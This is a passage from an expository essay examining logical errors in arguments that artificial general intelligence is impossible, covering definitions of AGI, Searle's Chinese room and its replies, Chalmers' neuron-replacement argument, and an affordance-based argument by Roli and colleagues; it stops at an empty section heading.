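# Errors in arguments that artificial general intelligence is impossible

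## What an argument that AGI is impossible must show

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to do, or learn to do, the range of intellectual tasks that humans can. Mark Gubrud used the phrase in 1997 in a paper on military technology. Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). The dispute over whether such a machine can exist is older than the name. Philosophers, mathematicians and cognitive scientists have argued that it cannot, on grounds that range from the biology of the brain to Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Many of their arguments rely on the fact that humans, the one undisputed case of general intelligence, have living brains and bodies. Others draw conclusions about real machines from a theorem about an idealised one.

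An impossibility argument concludes that AGI cannot exist or that nobody can build it. A forecast that AGI is a century away is a different claim, because the forecaster accepts that AGI can be built. Slow research progress is evidence for the forecast but may be irrelevant to whether AGI is possible.

### What counts as AGI

Most definitions of AGI in use are based on what a system can do. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, compared nine earlier accounts, from Alan Turing's imitation game to OpenAI's charter, and concluded that a definition should concern capabilities rather than the processes behind them. Under such a definition, an AGI need not think like a human, be conscious or have a body, although Morris and colleagues allow that a body might prove necessary for acquiring some of the knowledge that intellectual tasks require. They do require that an AGI be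 able to learn new tasks.

The words "or learn to do" matter because they include tasks that a machine cannot yet do but could learn. An essayist at The Hinternet, an online publication, had argued that AGI is impossible because no machine could perform every intellectual task that humans perform, including the secret rites of a single healer in Madagascar. After readers objected, the essayist conceded that defenders of AGI mean something weaker. A machine need not already know Karakalpak, a Turkic language of Uzbekistan, as long as it could learn the language as a linguist would. The essayist still suspects that people who talk about AGI have office work in mind and leave out tasks like the healer's without saying so. That is a fair warning about how to choose the range of tasks, but it gives no reason to think a machine could not cover that range.

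Researchers also disagree about how capable a machine must be to count as AGI. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, but not motor skills or the pooled expertise of all educated adults. Expert surveys often use a standard based on jobs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) records one such standard, under which machines must be able to carry out most professions as well as a typical human. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, claim that current language models, which learn from large bodies of text, already qualify. They argue that general intelligence requires neither perfection nor mastery of every field, because no individual human has these, according to Johnson's summary for the University of California.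 If they are right, current models are already a counterexample to every impossibility argument about capability. Hendrycks and colleagues had given GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, 57% on a scale where 100% is AGI, including a zero for storing new long-term memories. The disagreement is partly about what the models can do, but a good part of it is about what "AGI" means.

A rival tradition defines intelligence by its inner workings. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) describes this view, which it calls process-centric, as holding that genuine intelligence must reproduce human-like cognitive processes, and with them consciousness and real understanding. Anyone may define the word that way, but an argument that machines cannot be conscious then leaves open whether a machine could do physics, run a company and learn Korean. To rule out AGI in the capability sense, the argument needs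 the further premise that some intellectual task humans can do requires consciousness.

That premise is not absurd. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) treat consciousness and intelligence as independent in principle, but they find that the features that theories of consciousness identify overlap closely with the architecture that general intelligence seems to need. They suggest that more capable machines may therefore become stronger candidates for consciousness. Anyone who argues that machines can't have general intelligence because they can't be conscious has to show that general intelligence requires consciousness.

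### Four strengths of "impossible"

The word "cannot" covers several kinds of claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) lists ten sentences that contain it and are true for different reasons. Nobody can be a married bachelor, because of what the words mean. Nothing can travel faster than light, because of the laws of nature. Nobody can get from London to New York in under an hour, because no one has yet built a plane that fast. Variations on the London to New York example are enough to distinguish the four strengths of "cannot" that matter for AGI.

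A journey from London to New York that never leaves London is logically impossible, because the description contradicts itself. Showing this takes only logic and the meanings of the words. A journey between the two cities in a hundredth of a second is physically impossible, because they are about 5,600 kilometres apart and light takes nearly two hundredths of a second to travel that far. Showing this also requires a law of nature and a measurement.

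Moving all nine million Londoners to New York within the same hour breaks no law of physics, but it is practically impossible because it would take more aircraft, runways and fuel than anyone could assemble. An argument for practical impossibility has to estimate the cost and the resources, and the estimate has to hold for every way of doing the job, including ways nobody has tried. Getting one passenger from London to New York in under an hour is impossible only by present methods. Physics permits the trip, since a satellite in low orbit covers the distance in about twelve minutes. A survey of existing aircraft supports the claim that present methods can't do it, but that claim would stop being true once somebody built a fast enough aircraft.

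To show that AGI is logically impossible, an argument must find a contradiction in the idea of a machine that can learn what humans can. A claim of physical impossibility needs a law that rules out the machine without also ruling out the brain. Claims of practical impossibility usually rest on intractability. A problem is intractable when it can be solved in principle, but only with resources that grow too fast with the size of the problem. For example, finding the right setting of *n* on-off switches by trying them all takes up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> attempts, which is about a thousand for ten switches and more than the number of atoms in the observable universe for 300. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of theorems that bear on the field, puts intractability results in a separate category, as limits set by memory and computing power.

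The lack of long-term memory that Hendrycks and colleagues found is evidence only about present methods, which is the weakest kind. Such evidence also becomes outdated quickly. On their scale, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%, less than half the score of GPT-5, released two years later.

### Where an argument can go wrong

An argument is valid when its conclusion must be true if its premises are. It is sound when it is valid and its premises are true. "Machines write all weather forecasts; this is a weather forecast; so a machine wrote it" is valid but unsound, because people write some forecasts. An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, so a flaw in an argument that AGI is impossible shows at most that the argument fails to rule AGI out, not that AGI is possible.

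An argument equivocates when a word changes meaning between steps but the conclusion follows only if the meaning stays the same. Such an argument looks valid but is not, and writing out what the word means each time shows whether the inference still holds. The Hinternet essayist admitted to this error. The original essay defined AGI by "any intellectual task", but later dropped the word "intellectual" and treated little boys who tease their mother by saying "bow" for "cow" as evidence that machines fall short. The essayist stands by the broader point that much of human life is not the performance of intellectual tasks, which may well be right and is compatible with AGI. A scope shift occurs when an argument proves a claim about one class of things and concludes it about a different or wider class.

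One scope shift, called a quantifier shift, swaps the order of "every" and "some". Even if every lock has a key that opens it, there may be no single key that opens every lock. In logical notation, with *R*(*x*, *y*) for "*y* opens *x*", the step from ∀*x* ∃*y* *R*(*x*, *y*) to ∃*y* ∀*x* *R*(*x*, *y*) is invalid. The reverse step is valid, because if one key opens every lock, then every lock has a key. In arguments about AI, the error is to infer "there is a task that every learner fails" from "for each learner there is a task it fails". This does not follow, because two learners can each fail at a task the other does well.

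An argument can rule out AGI by showing that every machine fails at some task humans can do, even if the task differs from machine to machine. A theorem that covers every task mathematics can describe does not show this, because humans also fail at most tasks in that range, and the tasks that defeat machines may be among them.

An argument proves too much when its reasoning would also rule out something known to exist. Arguments against AGI can be checked against human intelligence. For example, according to the "no free lunch" theorems, as Brcic and Yampolskiy state them, all learning algorithms perform equally if every possible problem is equally likely. Using this to argue that no machine can learn a broad range of things well would prove too much, because the theorems cover any procedure that goes from data to predictions, including a person's, and people do learn a broad range of things.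 The argument wrongly assumes that the problems people meet are all equally likely. They are far from it, and Brcic and Yampolskiy note that some algorithms do better than others once the problems have more structure.

The objection that an argument proves too much shows that the argument contains an error, but not where the error is. A defender can answer the objection by identifying a difference between humans and machines that the argument actually depends on.

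### Models and the machines that run them

"Model" is the word most open to equivocation in this debate, and weather forecasting has an example of each of its senses. Meteorologists use equations that relate pressure, temperature, wind and moisture. A mathematician can study a simplified set of these equations without considering real weather and prove, for example, that two almost identical starting states end up far apart. Used this way, the equations are a formal model, which is a mathematical object that people prove theorems about. Formal systems in logic are also formal models, as is the Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory.

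A forecaster who uses the equations to predict Tuesday's rain is using them as a model of a target, that is, a description meant to predict or explain another system, here the atmosphere. The equations can then be inaccurate, which they could not be as pure mathematics.

A trained model is the program and parameters that machine learning produces. Engineers can train a neural network to predict the weather without writing the equations that govern the atmosphere into it. They feed it decades of weather records and adjust its millions of parameters until its output matches what the weather did next.

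The deployed system consists of the physical computer that runs the network in the forecasting centre, its memory, its feed of new satellite readings and its repeated calls to the network. If one run of the network predicts the weather six hours ahead, forty runs in a chain give a ten-day forecast, so a limit on a single run is not necessarily a limit on the system. Similarly, Burnell and colleagues recommend testing AI systems as a whole because instructions and tools change what a system can do. They acknowledge the drawback that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on the equipment around it, which is like saying that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

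One argument fails because it uses "model" in two senses. The argument is that every model leaves out part of what it describes, that an AI program is a model, and that an AI program therefore leaves out part of the mind. The first premise is about models that represent a target. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith held, in a passage that Ladkin quotes, that models must ignore some of their subject matter. The second premise is true of trained models. A language model is produced by training on text, and its makers need not have intended it to describe the mind.

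### From a theorem to a machine

A theorem about an idealised object implies nothing by itself about a physical machine. An argument that applies the theorem to a machine must say what in the machine matches each part of the formal model, and give reason to think the match is close enough for the result to carry over. For example, to conclude from the theorem about diverging starting states that the forecasting centre cannot predict next month's weather, one must add that the air behaves as the equations do and that the instruments have errors of a certain size. One must also say whether "predict" refers to the exact state of the sky or only the average temperature.

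Computer scientists debated this gap in the 1980s. Program verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a program does what it should. In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that the idea equivocates between algorithms, which are logical structures open to proof, and programs, which are causal models of those structures and not open to proof. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, replies that this objection works only against someone who thinks proof makes testing unnecessary. Newton's theorems also concern a mathematical model, and they were accurate enough to land people on the moon. Fetzer's objection proves too much, because it would also rule out theoretical physics.

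Anyone arguing that AGI is impossible still needs to be careful about assumptions. Paulson gives the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer) whose functions all have proofs. Its developers still test the code assumed to be correct in the proofs, and how fast the kernel runs. The assumptions behind theorems about what machines cannot do need checking too. Brcic and Yampolskiy found that some of the theorems they surveyed were too specific, or rested on unstated assumptions that limit where they apply.

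### Substrate and multiple realisability

A substrate is the material and physical organisation in which a process runs, such as living neurons or silicon chips. Multiple realisability is the thesis that the same function or mental state can occur in different substrates. Arithmetic is a clear example, since a clerk with a pencil can carry out the same weather calculation as a computer, though much more slowly. Philosophers disagree about how far the thesis extends beyond such cases, and this disagreement bears most directly on whether intelligence requires a living body.

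A substrate-necessity claim is the claim that intelligence can occur only in a particular kind of substrate. Every undisputed case so far runs on neurons, but that does not establish the claim, because the same would be true if neurons were merely the first substrate to produce intelligence. The claim needs an account of what neurons contribute that nothing else could. A person can also consistently hold that pain requires living tissue and that planning a journey does not, so to rule out AGI, an argument that consciousness requires biology must also show that general intelligence does.

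## Searle's argument that programs lack the causal powers of brains

The American philosopher John Searle gave the best-known account of what neurons might contribute. He held that brains have causal powers that produce minds, and that no machine acquires those powers merely by running a program. He did not claim that silicon machines cannot be intelligent, though writers often cite him as having shown this.

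### The Chinese room

In the 1970s, Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. Given a story in which a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out without paying, such a program could answer that he did not eat the hamburger, although the story does not include this detail. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) coined the term "strong AI" for the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands such a story and has a mind. He did not object to "weak AI", the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind.

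To test strong AI, Searle imagined doing the computer's work himself. He sits in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing, which he can't read. People outside pass in a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. They then pass in a third batch, with more rules that tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back. The rules identify symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script (background knowledge about restaurants, for example), the second a story and the third questions. They call the symbols he hands back answers, and the English rules a program.

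In time his answers become indistinguishable from those of a native Chinese speaker. He answers questions about English stories equally well, but he understands the English and doesn't understand a word of the Chinese, even though he is running the program for Chinese. Searle argued that running the program is therefore not enough for understanding, and that a computer running it has nothing that the person in the room lacks.

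*Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (Searle, 1990) presents the argument in numbered steps. "Syntax" here means the rules for handling symbols by their shape, and "semantics" means what the symbols are about.

- Axiom 1: Programs are syntactic.
- Axiom 2: Human minds have semantics.
- Axiom 3: Syntax is neither the same thing as semantics nor sufficient for it.
- Conclusion 1: Programs are neither the same thing as minds nor sufficient for them.
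- Axiom 4: Brains cause minds.
- Conclusion 2: Any other system that causes minds must have causal powers at least equal to those of brains.
- Conclusion 3: An artificial brain would have to duplicate those powers, and could not do so just by running a program.
- Conclusion 4: Brains do not produce minds solely by running a program.

Most of the dispute is about Axiom 3. Searle regarded it as a logical truth and defended it with a variation on the Chinese room. In this version, he decides to treat the Chinese symbols as moves in a chess game, while a woman watching through the window reads them as stock-market predictions. The shapes of the symbols don't determine which reading is right, so Searle concluded that the symbols have no meaning of their own.

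The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland replied with a parody. Someone who waves a bar magnet in a dark room sees no light, and might wrongly conclude that light cannot be electromagnetic. Perhaps it is equally wrong to conclude from the Chinese room that symbol handling cannot amount to understanding. Searle answered that electromagnetic waves have physical effects, whereas symbols considered as pure abstractions have none, so there is nothing further to discover about them. This is a good answer for an abstract program, but a weaker one for a computer, which has physical effects like any other object.

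### Not sufficient, but not impossible

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Chinese Room Argument* restates the core of Searle's argument as two premises and a conclusion. If strong AI is true, there is a program that makes any system that runs it understand Chinese. Searle could run that program without understanding Chinese. Therefore, strong AI is false.

*R*(*x*, *p*) means "*x* runs program *p*" and *U*(*x*) means "*x* understands Chinese". Strong AI is the claim that for some *p*, ∀*x* (*R*(*x*, *p*) → *U*(*x*)). Searle in his room is meant as a counterexample for any proposed program: ∃*x* (*R*(*x*, *p*) ∧ ¬*U*(*x*)). One counterexample refutes a claim about every system. But showing that no computer can understand Chinese would require something like ∀*x* (*R*(*x*, *p*) → ¬*U*(*x*)), and inferring that from a single case is a scope shift.

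Searle could not have accepted the stronger formula, because he thought that people also run any number of programs, in the sense that programs can describe what people do. He did say flatly that Schank's computer understood nothing. Yet ten years later he wrote that there was no logically compelling reason why a computer could not give off consciousness as it gives off heat. He considered the idea scientifically out of the question, but added that the Chinese room was not meant to refute it.

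Asked whether a machine could think, Searle replied that it obviously could, since humans are such machines. He thought an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours would think too. He considered it an empirical question whether a different chemistry could also produce thought, like whether something other than chlorophyll can carry out photosynthesis. When some critics told him that engineers might one day build devices with whatever causal processes turn out to matter, he objected only that this abandoned the precise thesis he was attacking. In 1990 he called the question of whether only biological systems can think "up for grabs".

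### From "equal causal powers" to "only neurons"

Readers have nevertheless taken Searle to claim that a mind requires a biological substrate. The biologist John Maynard Smith wrote in 1990 that Searle would deny consciousness to a computer simply because it consists of transistors instead of neurons. Searle corrected him in a letter to The New York Review of Books, and Maynard Smith withdrew the attribution. *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism*, a 2025 essay against AGI, still cites Searle for the claim that genuine understanding requires the specific biochemical processes of brains. It adds that silicon computers lack these processes, however sophisticated their programs.

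Searle's premise in 1980 was that certain brain processes are *sufficient* for a mind. It doesn't follow that they are necessary. A gas flame is sufficient to boil a kettle, but an electric element can boil it too. Searle did encourage readers to think the brain processes were necessary. He called stones, toilet paper and water pipes the wrong kind of stuff to have a mind, and he thought mental states were as likely as milk production to depend on their specific biochemistry. But these are conjectures about materials, and his story of a man shuffling symbols gives no evidence for them.

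The slide is easy to make because "equal causal powers" can mean two things. One is that whatever produces a mind must have the power to produce a mind. Searle meant this, and wrote in his letter: "I hope that sounds tautological, because it is." His comparisons fit that meaning. An electric engine needs the same power output as a petrol engine to drive a car as fast, but it doesn't need to burn anything. Aeroplanes must overcome gravity as birds do, but they don't need feathers.

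The phrase can also mean that a thinking machine must share particular biochemical powers with neurons. That would rule out many machines, but it needs support that Searle never claimed to have. Someone would have to name the powers, show that thought depends on them, and show that silicon cannot supply them or a substitute. Engineers can name and measure the power needed for flight, which is lift, but there is no agreed equivalent for consciousness. In his reply to the letter, Maynard Smith asked what consciousness depends on if it depends neither on what the units are made of nor on how they are arranged.

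The question is easier for AGI defined by capability, because giving a machine the tasks shows whether it has the power it needs.

### Systems, robots and simulated brains

The most common objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise all of it, do the calculations in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese.

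This answer assumes that a person understands whatever any part of him understands. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jack Copeland denied this, using the example of catching a cricket ball. Modules in the brain solve tensor equations to make the catch possible, but few cricketers could solve one. The philosopher David Cole suggested asking the room in Chinese how tall it is and what it had for breakfast. The answers would not be Searle's. If anyone understands the questions, it is a distinct person whose beliefs and memories come from the program, so Searle's own ignorance of Chinese doesn't show whether that person understands it. These objections show that Searle's inference fails, but they don't show whether the system understands. Searle complained that defenders of the systems reply merely insist that it does, and he was right about some versions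 of the reply.

The robot reply is based on the idea that people know what a hamburger is because they have seen and eaten one. Its proponents argue that if the computer is put in a robot with a camera and limbs, its symbols will be connected to things too. Searle responded by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this, and the symbols are still squiggles to him. He also observed that anyone who makes this reply concedes that symbol handling alone is not enough.

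Jerry Fodor, a leading defender of the view that thinking is computation, accepted that concession but attacked the rest of Searle's argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor held that Searle shows that a little man inside the robot is the wrong sort of causal link between symbols and the world, and then concludes that no link would be the right sort. Causal links also weaken the argument from the bored chess player. If a symbol appears when a hamburger is in front of the camera, and makes the robot's arm reach for the hamburger, an onlooker is less free to say that the symbol stands for a bishop.

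The brain-simulator reply proposes a program that copies every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker. Searle replaced the neurons with water pipes. In his version, a man follows instructions for which valves to turn, each connection corresponds to a synapse, and the right sequence produces the answers in Chinese. He thought it absurd that the man and the pipes together could understand Chinese. He argued that the program copies the pattern of the firings but not their power to produce mental states. He later extended the argument to neural networks, which include today's language models. He imagined a gymnasium full of people who speak only English, each doing the work of one node. He saw no difference between the gymnasium and the Chinese room, because a single unit can do step by step any computation that many units do in parallel.

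The encyclopedia notes that the argument now has a different basis. The original case relied on something Searle could report, that he didn't understand Chinese, while the pipe example relies on an intuition that plumbing doesn't understand anything. The inventor Ray Kurzweil pointed out that similar reasoning would show that brains don't understand either, since they work by shifting concentrations of chemicals that mean nothing in themselves. If so, the argument proves too much. Searle could reply that brains have the relevant causal powers and pipes do not, but nobody has identified those powers.

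### Simulated storms and real proofs

Searle's answer about the water pipes rests on a general point about simulation. He wrote that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to make anyone wet, so we shouldn't expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything. Likewise, nobody can drive a car by simulating the combustion of petrol, or digest a pizza with a simulated stomach.

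All of that is true, but how much it matters depends on the output. A simulated storm doesn't make the ground wet; it produces numbers that describe wet ground. But if a program simulating a mathematician prints a sequence of statements, each of which follows from the ones before, it has produced an actual proof. The printed proof isn't missing anything that corresponds to the water, and anyone who checks it can rely on the theorem.

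Alan Turing wrote a chess program in 1948 for what he called a paper machine, a person who follows written instructions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the operator need not know the rules of chess, or even that the symbols are chess moves. An opponent who is checkmated has lost whether the operator is playing chess or only simulating it. Searle himself said that his adding machine had calculating capacities but no intentionality, the way mental states are about things, and he did not suggest that its sums were only simulated.

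So a simulation can produce the real output when that output is information, such as a diagnosis, a translation or a bridge design, but not when it is a substance, a force or a physical change, such as milk or heat. Some tasks involve both. A simulated aeroplane cannot carry passengers, but the program that lands it might land a real one if the simulation was accurate enough and engineers connect the program to real instruments and controls.

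The dispute is over whether a simulated brain would be conscious. If pain is like wetness, a simulated brain feels none, however accurately it copies the firing of neurons. Searle may be right about that, but it wouldn't affect whether the machine can prove theorems. One can also reasonably doubt that anyone could simulate a mathematician accurately enough to get good proofs. That doubt needs a separate argument, because the storm example shows only that a simulated storm makes nothing wet, even if the simulation is perfect.

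### Replacing neurons one at a time

The philosopher David Chalmers tried to show that what a system is made of makes no difference even to consciousness. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), he defended the principle that two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same experiences. He used "functional organisation" to mean the pattern in which a system's parts affect one another and turn inputs into outputs. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.

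Suppose the principle is false, and a silicon duplicate of a person, which Chalmers calls Robot, has the same organisation as the person but feels nothing. Suppose also that the person's neurons are replaced one at a time with chips, each responding to its neighbours exactly as the original neuron did, until only chips remain. The person's behaviour never changes, because the organisation stays the same. But the series starts with full consciousness and ends with none, so consciousness must either vanish suddenly or fade along the way.

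If consciousness vanishes suddenly as chips replace neurons, then replacing a single neuron could eliminate an entire field of experience, and Chalmers knew of no law of nature with such a discontinuity. If it fades gradually, consider Joe, his name for someone halfway through the replacement. At a basketball game, Joe talks about the bright red and yellow uniforms but experiences a tepid pink. He is rational and attentive, yet wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing. Chalmers found this far less plausible than consciousness staying the same throughout, in which case Robot, the system with only chips, is conscious too. He offered the argument as a reason to believe this, without claiming to prove it.

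Searle had already described the partly replaced brain differently in a 1992 book. His patient realises that he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice report a red object in front of him. Chalmers replied that nothing in the patient's brain could produce this new thought. The surviving neurons are doing what they always did, and Searle would be unlikely to attribute the thought to the chips.

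For anyone interested in consciousness, the more serious objection is that sudden loss and fading may not be the only possibilities. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, relies partly on the idea that consciousness is vague. There is no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald, and perhaps some systems are likewise neither definitely conscious nor definitely unconscious. The series could then pass through such cases on the way from a conscious brain to unconscious chips, without a sudden break and without anyone in Joe's position. If that is possible, the replacement argument does not establish that silicon can be conscious.

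Only a different objection would threaten AGI, namely that no chip can do a neuron's job, perhaps because what neurons do is not computable. Chalmers saw little evidence for this, and noted that his principle would still hold if it were true, since there would be no silicon duplicate for the principle to apply to. Searle also raised the possibility that the patient gradually becomes paralysed as chips replace his neurons. Of the imagined outcomes, this is the only one in which the silicon brain does less than the original. In the others, the patient talks and works as before, and the dispute is about what he feels. Even if paralysis did result, it would rule out only machines that copy the brain neuron by neuron.

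### An argument that grants the performance

In the Chinese room too, Searle stipulated that the answers are as good as a native speaker's. He said that in the room he passes the Turing test for understanding Chinese, which requires a machine's performance to be indistinguishable from a person's. In his letter to The New York Review of Books, he accepted that computers could in principle outperform people at many activities, much as steam shovels outdig a man with a shovel. The Churchlands argued against Searle in Scientific American (1990), but the two sides did not disagree there about what computers might do. The Churchlands held that a computer with the right program and enough memory and time can compute any rule-governed function from inputs to outputs.

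Searle meant his argument to cover any program, including one whose rules tell the man to write new rules in a notebook and follow them later, so saying that a fixed rule book cannot learn does not help either.

The usual argument from the Chinese room against AGI is that computers do not understand, that general intelligence requires understanding, and that computers therefore cannot have general intelligence. This argument uses "understand" in two senses. In the first premise it refers to mental content or, in Searle's later summaries, to consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the 1980 argument does not directly support this shift to consciousness. The second premise is plausible only if understanding means being able to answer, explain and apply what one has learned, and the man in the room can do all of that in Chinese. Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and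 the Turing Test*, mentions people who accept that language models have passed the Turing test but hold, in line with the Chinese room argument, that the models are not intelligent. Their position is consistent, but it does not imply a limit on what the models can do.

*Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* contains a clear example of this error. In August 2025 Google's Gemini model got stuck in loops on some problems and printed expressions of frustration. The essay says that Gemini had no subjective experience of ignorance and "thus" lacked the ability to say "I don't know". It attributes this explanation to Gemini, whose account of itself is weak evidence if the model has no self-awareness. A pocket calculator displays an error when someone divides by zero, though it presumably feels nothing. Searle's rule book could include the Chinese for "I don't know" and instructions for when to hand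 it out. The looping was a real failure of performance, but a lack of experience does not explain it.

A defender can fairly point out that Searle granted the room's performance only for the sake of argument, and that a rule book as good as the one he imagined might be impossible to write. But if a lack of understanding must eventually spoil the answers, the man in the room would give himself away, and the premise of Searle's thought experiment would be false. Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist who has defended Searle against the systems reply, has asked whether any machine could pass the Turing test without using abilities to sense and move. That question is about performance, and answering it would require evidence about bodies and senses.

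## The argument that general intelligence requires a living body

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) argue in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* that only living things can discover new uses for the objects around them, and that a machine running a program will therefore always fail at part of what general intelligence requires. Searle, by contrast, was willing to suppose that a machine could perform as well as a person.

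The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a similar case from the 1960s onwards. He held that people handle everyday situations through bodily skill, without applying rules. A carpenter picks up a chisel the right way round without consulting a list of facts about chisels, and Dreyfus doubted that any such list could replace the skill. He was criticising programs that relied on facts and rules written by hand. Roli and colleagues credit him with an early account of the frame problem, the difficulty of specifying what is relevant in a given situation. They extend his criticism to programs that learn.

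### The uses of an engine block

The psychologist James Gibson used the word "affordance" for what an environment offers a creature, whether helpful or harmful. For example, a step affords climbing. Roli and colleagues use this idea to argue roughly as follows.

1. A generally intelligent system must be able to find and exploit new affordances.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, or deduce one use from another.
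3. An algorithm works by deduction within an "ontology", a set of objects, properties and operations that its designers fix beforehand, explicitly or implicitly.
4. An algorithm therefore cannot find a use that its ontology neither contains nor implies.
5. Robots are no exception, because an algorithm still controls the robot.
6. Therefore no algorithm can be generally intelligent, with or without a robot body.

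The main example is an engine block. Its designers meant it to drive a car, but it can also serve as the chassis of a tractor or as a paperweight, its cylinders can hold wine bottles, and its corners can crack coconuts. Someone who knows only that the block is heavy enough to hold down paper can't deduce that it has hard, sharp corners.

Roli and colleagues compare a program to a box of Lego. The bricks fit together in a vast number of ways, but their shapes determine which ways are possible. A child with sticky tape and a knife can join and cut the bricks in ways that no list of parts covers. They think that organisms can go beyond a fixed set of possibilities in this way, but that programs can't.

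They limit their conclusion to machines equivalent to a Turing machine and leave open whether robots built from living cells could do better. Their conclusion still covers every program that runs on an ordinary computer, including all of today's trained models.

### From "no complete list" to "no new use"

It is plausible that nobody can list every use of an engine block, since someone else can probably think of a use the list leaves out. But ruling out AGI this way requires a use that people can find and no algorithm can. Inferring that from the incompleteness of lists is a quantifier shift, because each list may leave out a different use. People have never had a complete list of uses, and a system doesn't need one to find another use.

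Roli and colleagues nearly grant this. They say that one can always extend a formal model to include a behaviour that did not fit, but that the process never ends. The same is true of a person's education. They need to show that a program cannot make these extensions itself, and for this they rely on the claim that its ontology is fixed.

### A fixed program in an open world

In one sense a robot's program is fixed. It is a rule *f* that takes the program's internal state and the latest sensor reading and returns a new state and a motor command. Engineers could in principle list every possible state, reading and command. But what happens after a motor command depends on the world, which follows its own rule *g*. Whether the robot can crack a coconut on an engine block therefore depends on both *f* and *g*. The engineers fix only *f*, and they needn't know much about *g*. If they move the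 robot to a room with a marble step and no engine block, it may learn to crack coconuts on the step, though nobody has changed its program.

So the step from "the program's states are formally fixed" to "the uses a physical robot can find are fixed" shifts the scope from the program alone to the program in its surroundings. Roli and colleagues say that a robot's behaviour results from its program, body and environment together, and that robots can learn useful patterns of sensing and moving from experience. Yet they conclude that a body does not help, because the control program "can only operate deductively".

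A thermostat that averages its last ten readings also operates deductively, in the sense that each step follows from the one before. But its output depends on the room's temperature, which no one could deduce from the program. Likewise, a robot can apply a fixed learning rule to the results of its own movements and gain information about coconuts that its makers never had.

Their argument works better for purely virtual worlds. In Avida, a simulation of evolution, digital "organisms" can evolve to live on new food sources, but only those the programmers made edible when they set up the simulation. Here the programmers wrote *g* as well as *f*. Roli and colleagues report that such simulations always stall at some level of complexity, and they may be right about why. The argument is weaker for a robot in a kitchen, because nobody programmed the kitchen.

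*Redefining Affordance via Computational Rationality* (2025) distinguishes the actions an object affords from an agent's perception of them. On this account, a chair affords sitting whether or not anyone notices. The agent never observes this directly, but infers from limited sensory input what it could do and picks the action with the highest predicted utility and confidence. This theory doesn't prove that a machine could match a person at inferring and choosing actions, but it does treat affordances algorithmically without listing them in advance.

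A robot's sensors and motors limit what it can notice and do, but so do a person's eyes and muscles. A person can discover that an engine block cracks coconuts without gaining a new sense organ. If fixed sensors and a fixed repertoire of movements ruled out such discoveries in robots, they would rule them out in people too.

Roli and colleagues also claim that an AI system's outputs depend entirely on its inputs, so none of its behaviour comes from the history of its internal organisation. A commenter in the forum thread *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* replies that this history is just memory, and that language models have gigabytes of it in the parameters they learned in training. This is a good answer to the claim as stated, since two copies of a network respond differently to the same input if they were trained differently. But it doesn't address what Roli and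 colleagues regard as special about organisms, which is that their organisation maintains itself.

### How long the robot would have to search

The best part of Roli and colleagues' case is the example of a robot that has to open coconuts with only an engine block as a tool. By moving at random, the robot might bump into the block and register that it is hard and sharp. But it might also push the block to the left, and it has no way of knowing that hardness will be useful and that moving the block left will not. If the solution takes several steps and none of them brings visible progress, the robot can't tell that it is getting closer. They conclude that success would be "blind luck over some unknown time scale".

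Suppose the robot chooses among ten actions at each step, only one sequence works, and it gets no hints. A five-step solution then takes about 10<sup>5</sup> attempts on average, or twelve days at ten seconds each. A ten-step solution takes about 10<sup>10</sup> attempts, or more than three thousand years. This difficulty is real but practical, and it depends on the number of steps and on how much guidance the search has. Roli and colleagues estimate neither. If the robot had already learned from broken plates and eggs that hard edges break things, and this left two plausible actions per step, the ten-step solution would take about a thousand attempts, or three hours.

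Animals also have to narrow the search. Roli and colleagues cite New Caledonian crows that solve problems in several steps. A crow trying sequences at random would starve before finding one that worked, so something in its inheritance or experience must guide what it tries. Roli and colleagues call this ability "semiosis", or meaning-making, but they don't identify a step in it that a machine couldn't carry out.

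They accept that a program could work out how to open the coconut if it knew that the engine block has hard corners, that hitting breakable things against hard corners breaks them, and that coconuts are breakable. They say this would not count as discovering a new use, because the use was already implicit in what the program knew. By that standard, a shipwrecked sailor who knows the same three facts and cracks a coconut on an engine block has not discovered a new use either. They apply the same standard to deep learning, whose ontology they say is implicit in the algorithm and the training. If any success is taken to show that the solution was already implicit, no machine could ever be a counterexample, and the claim is no longer about what machines can do.

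### Goals and staying alive

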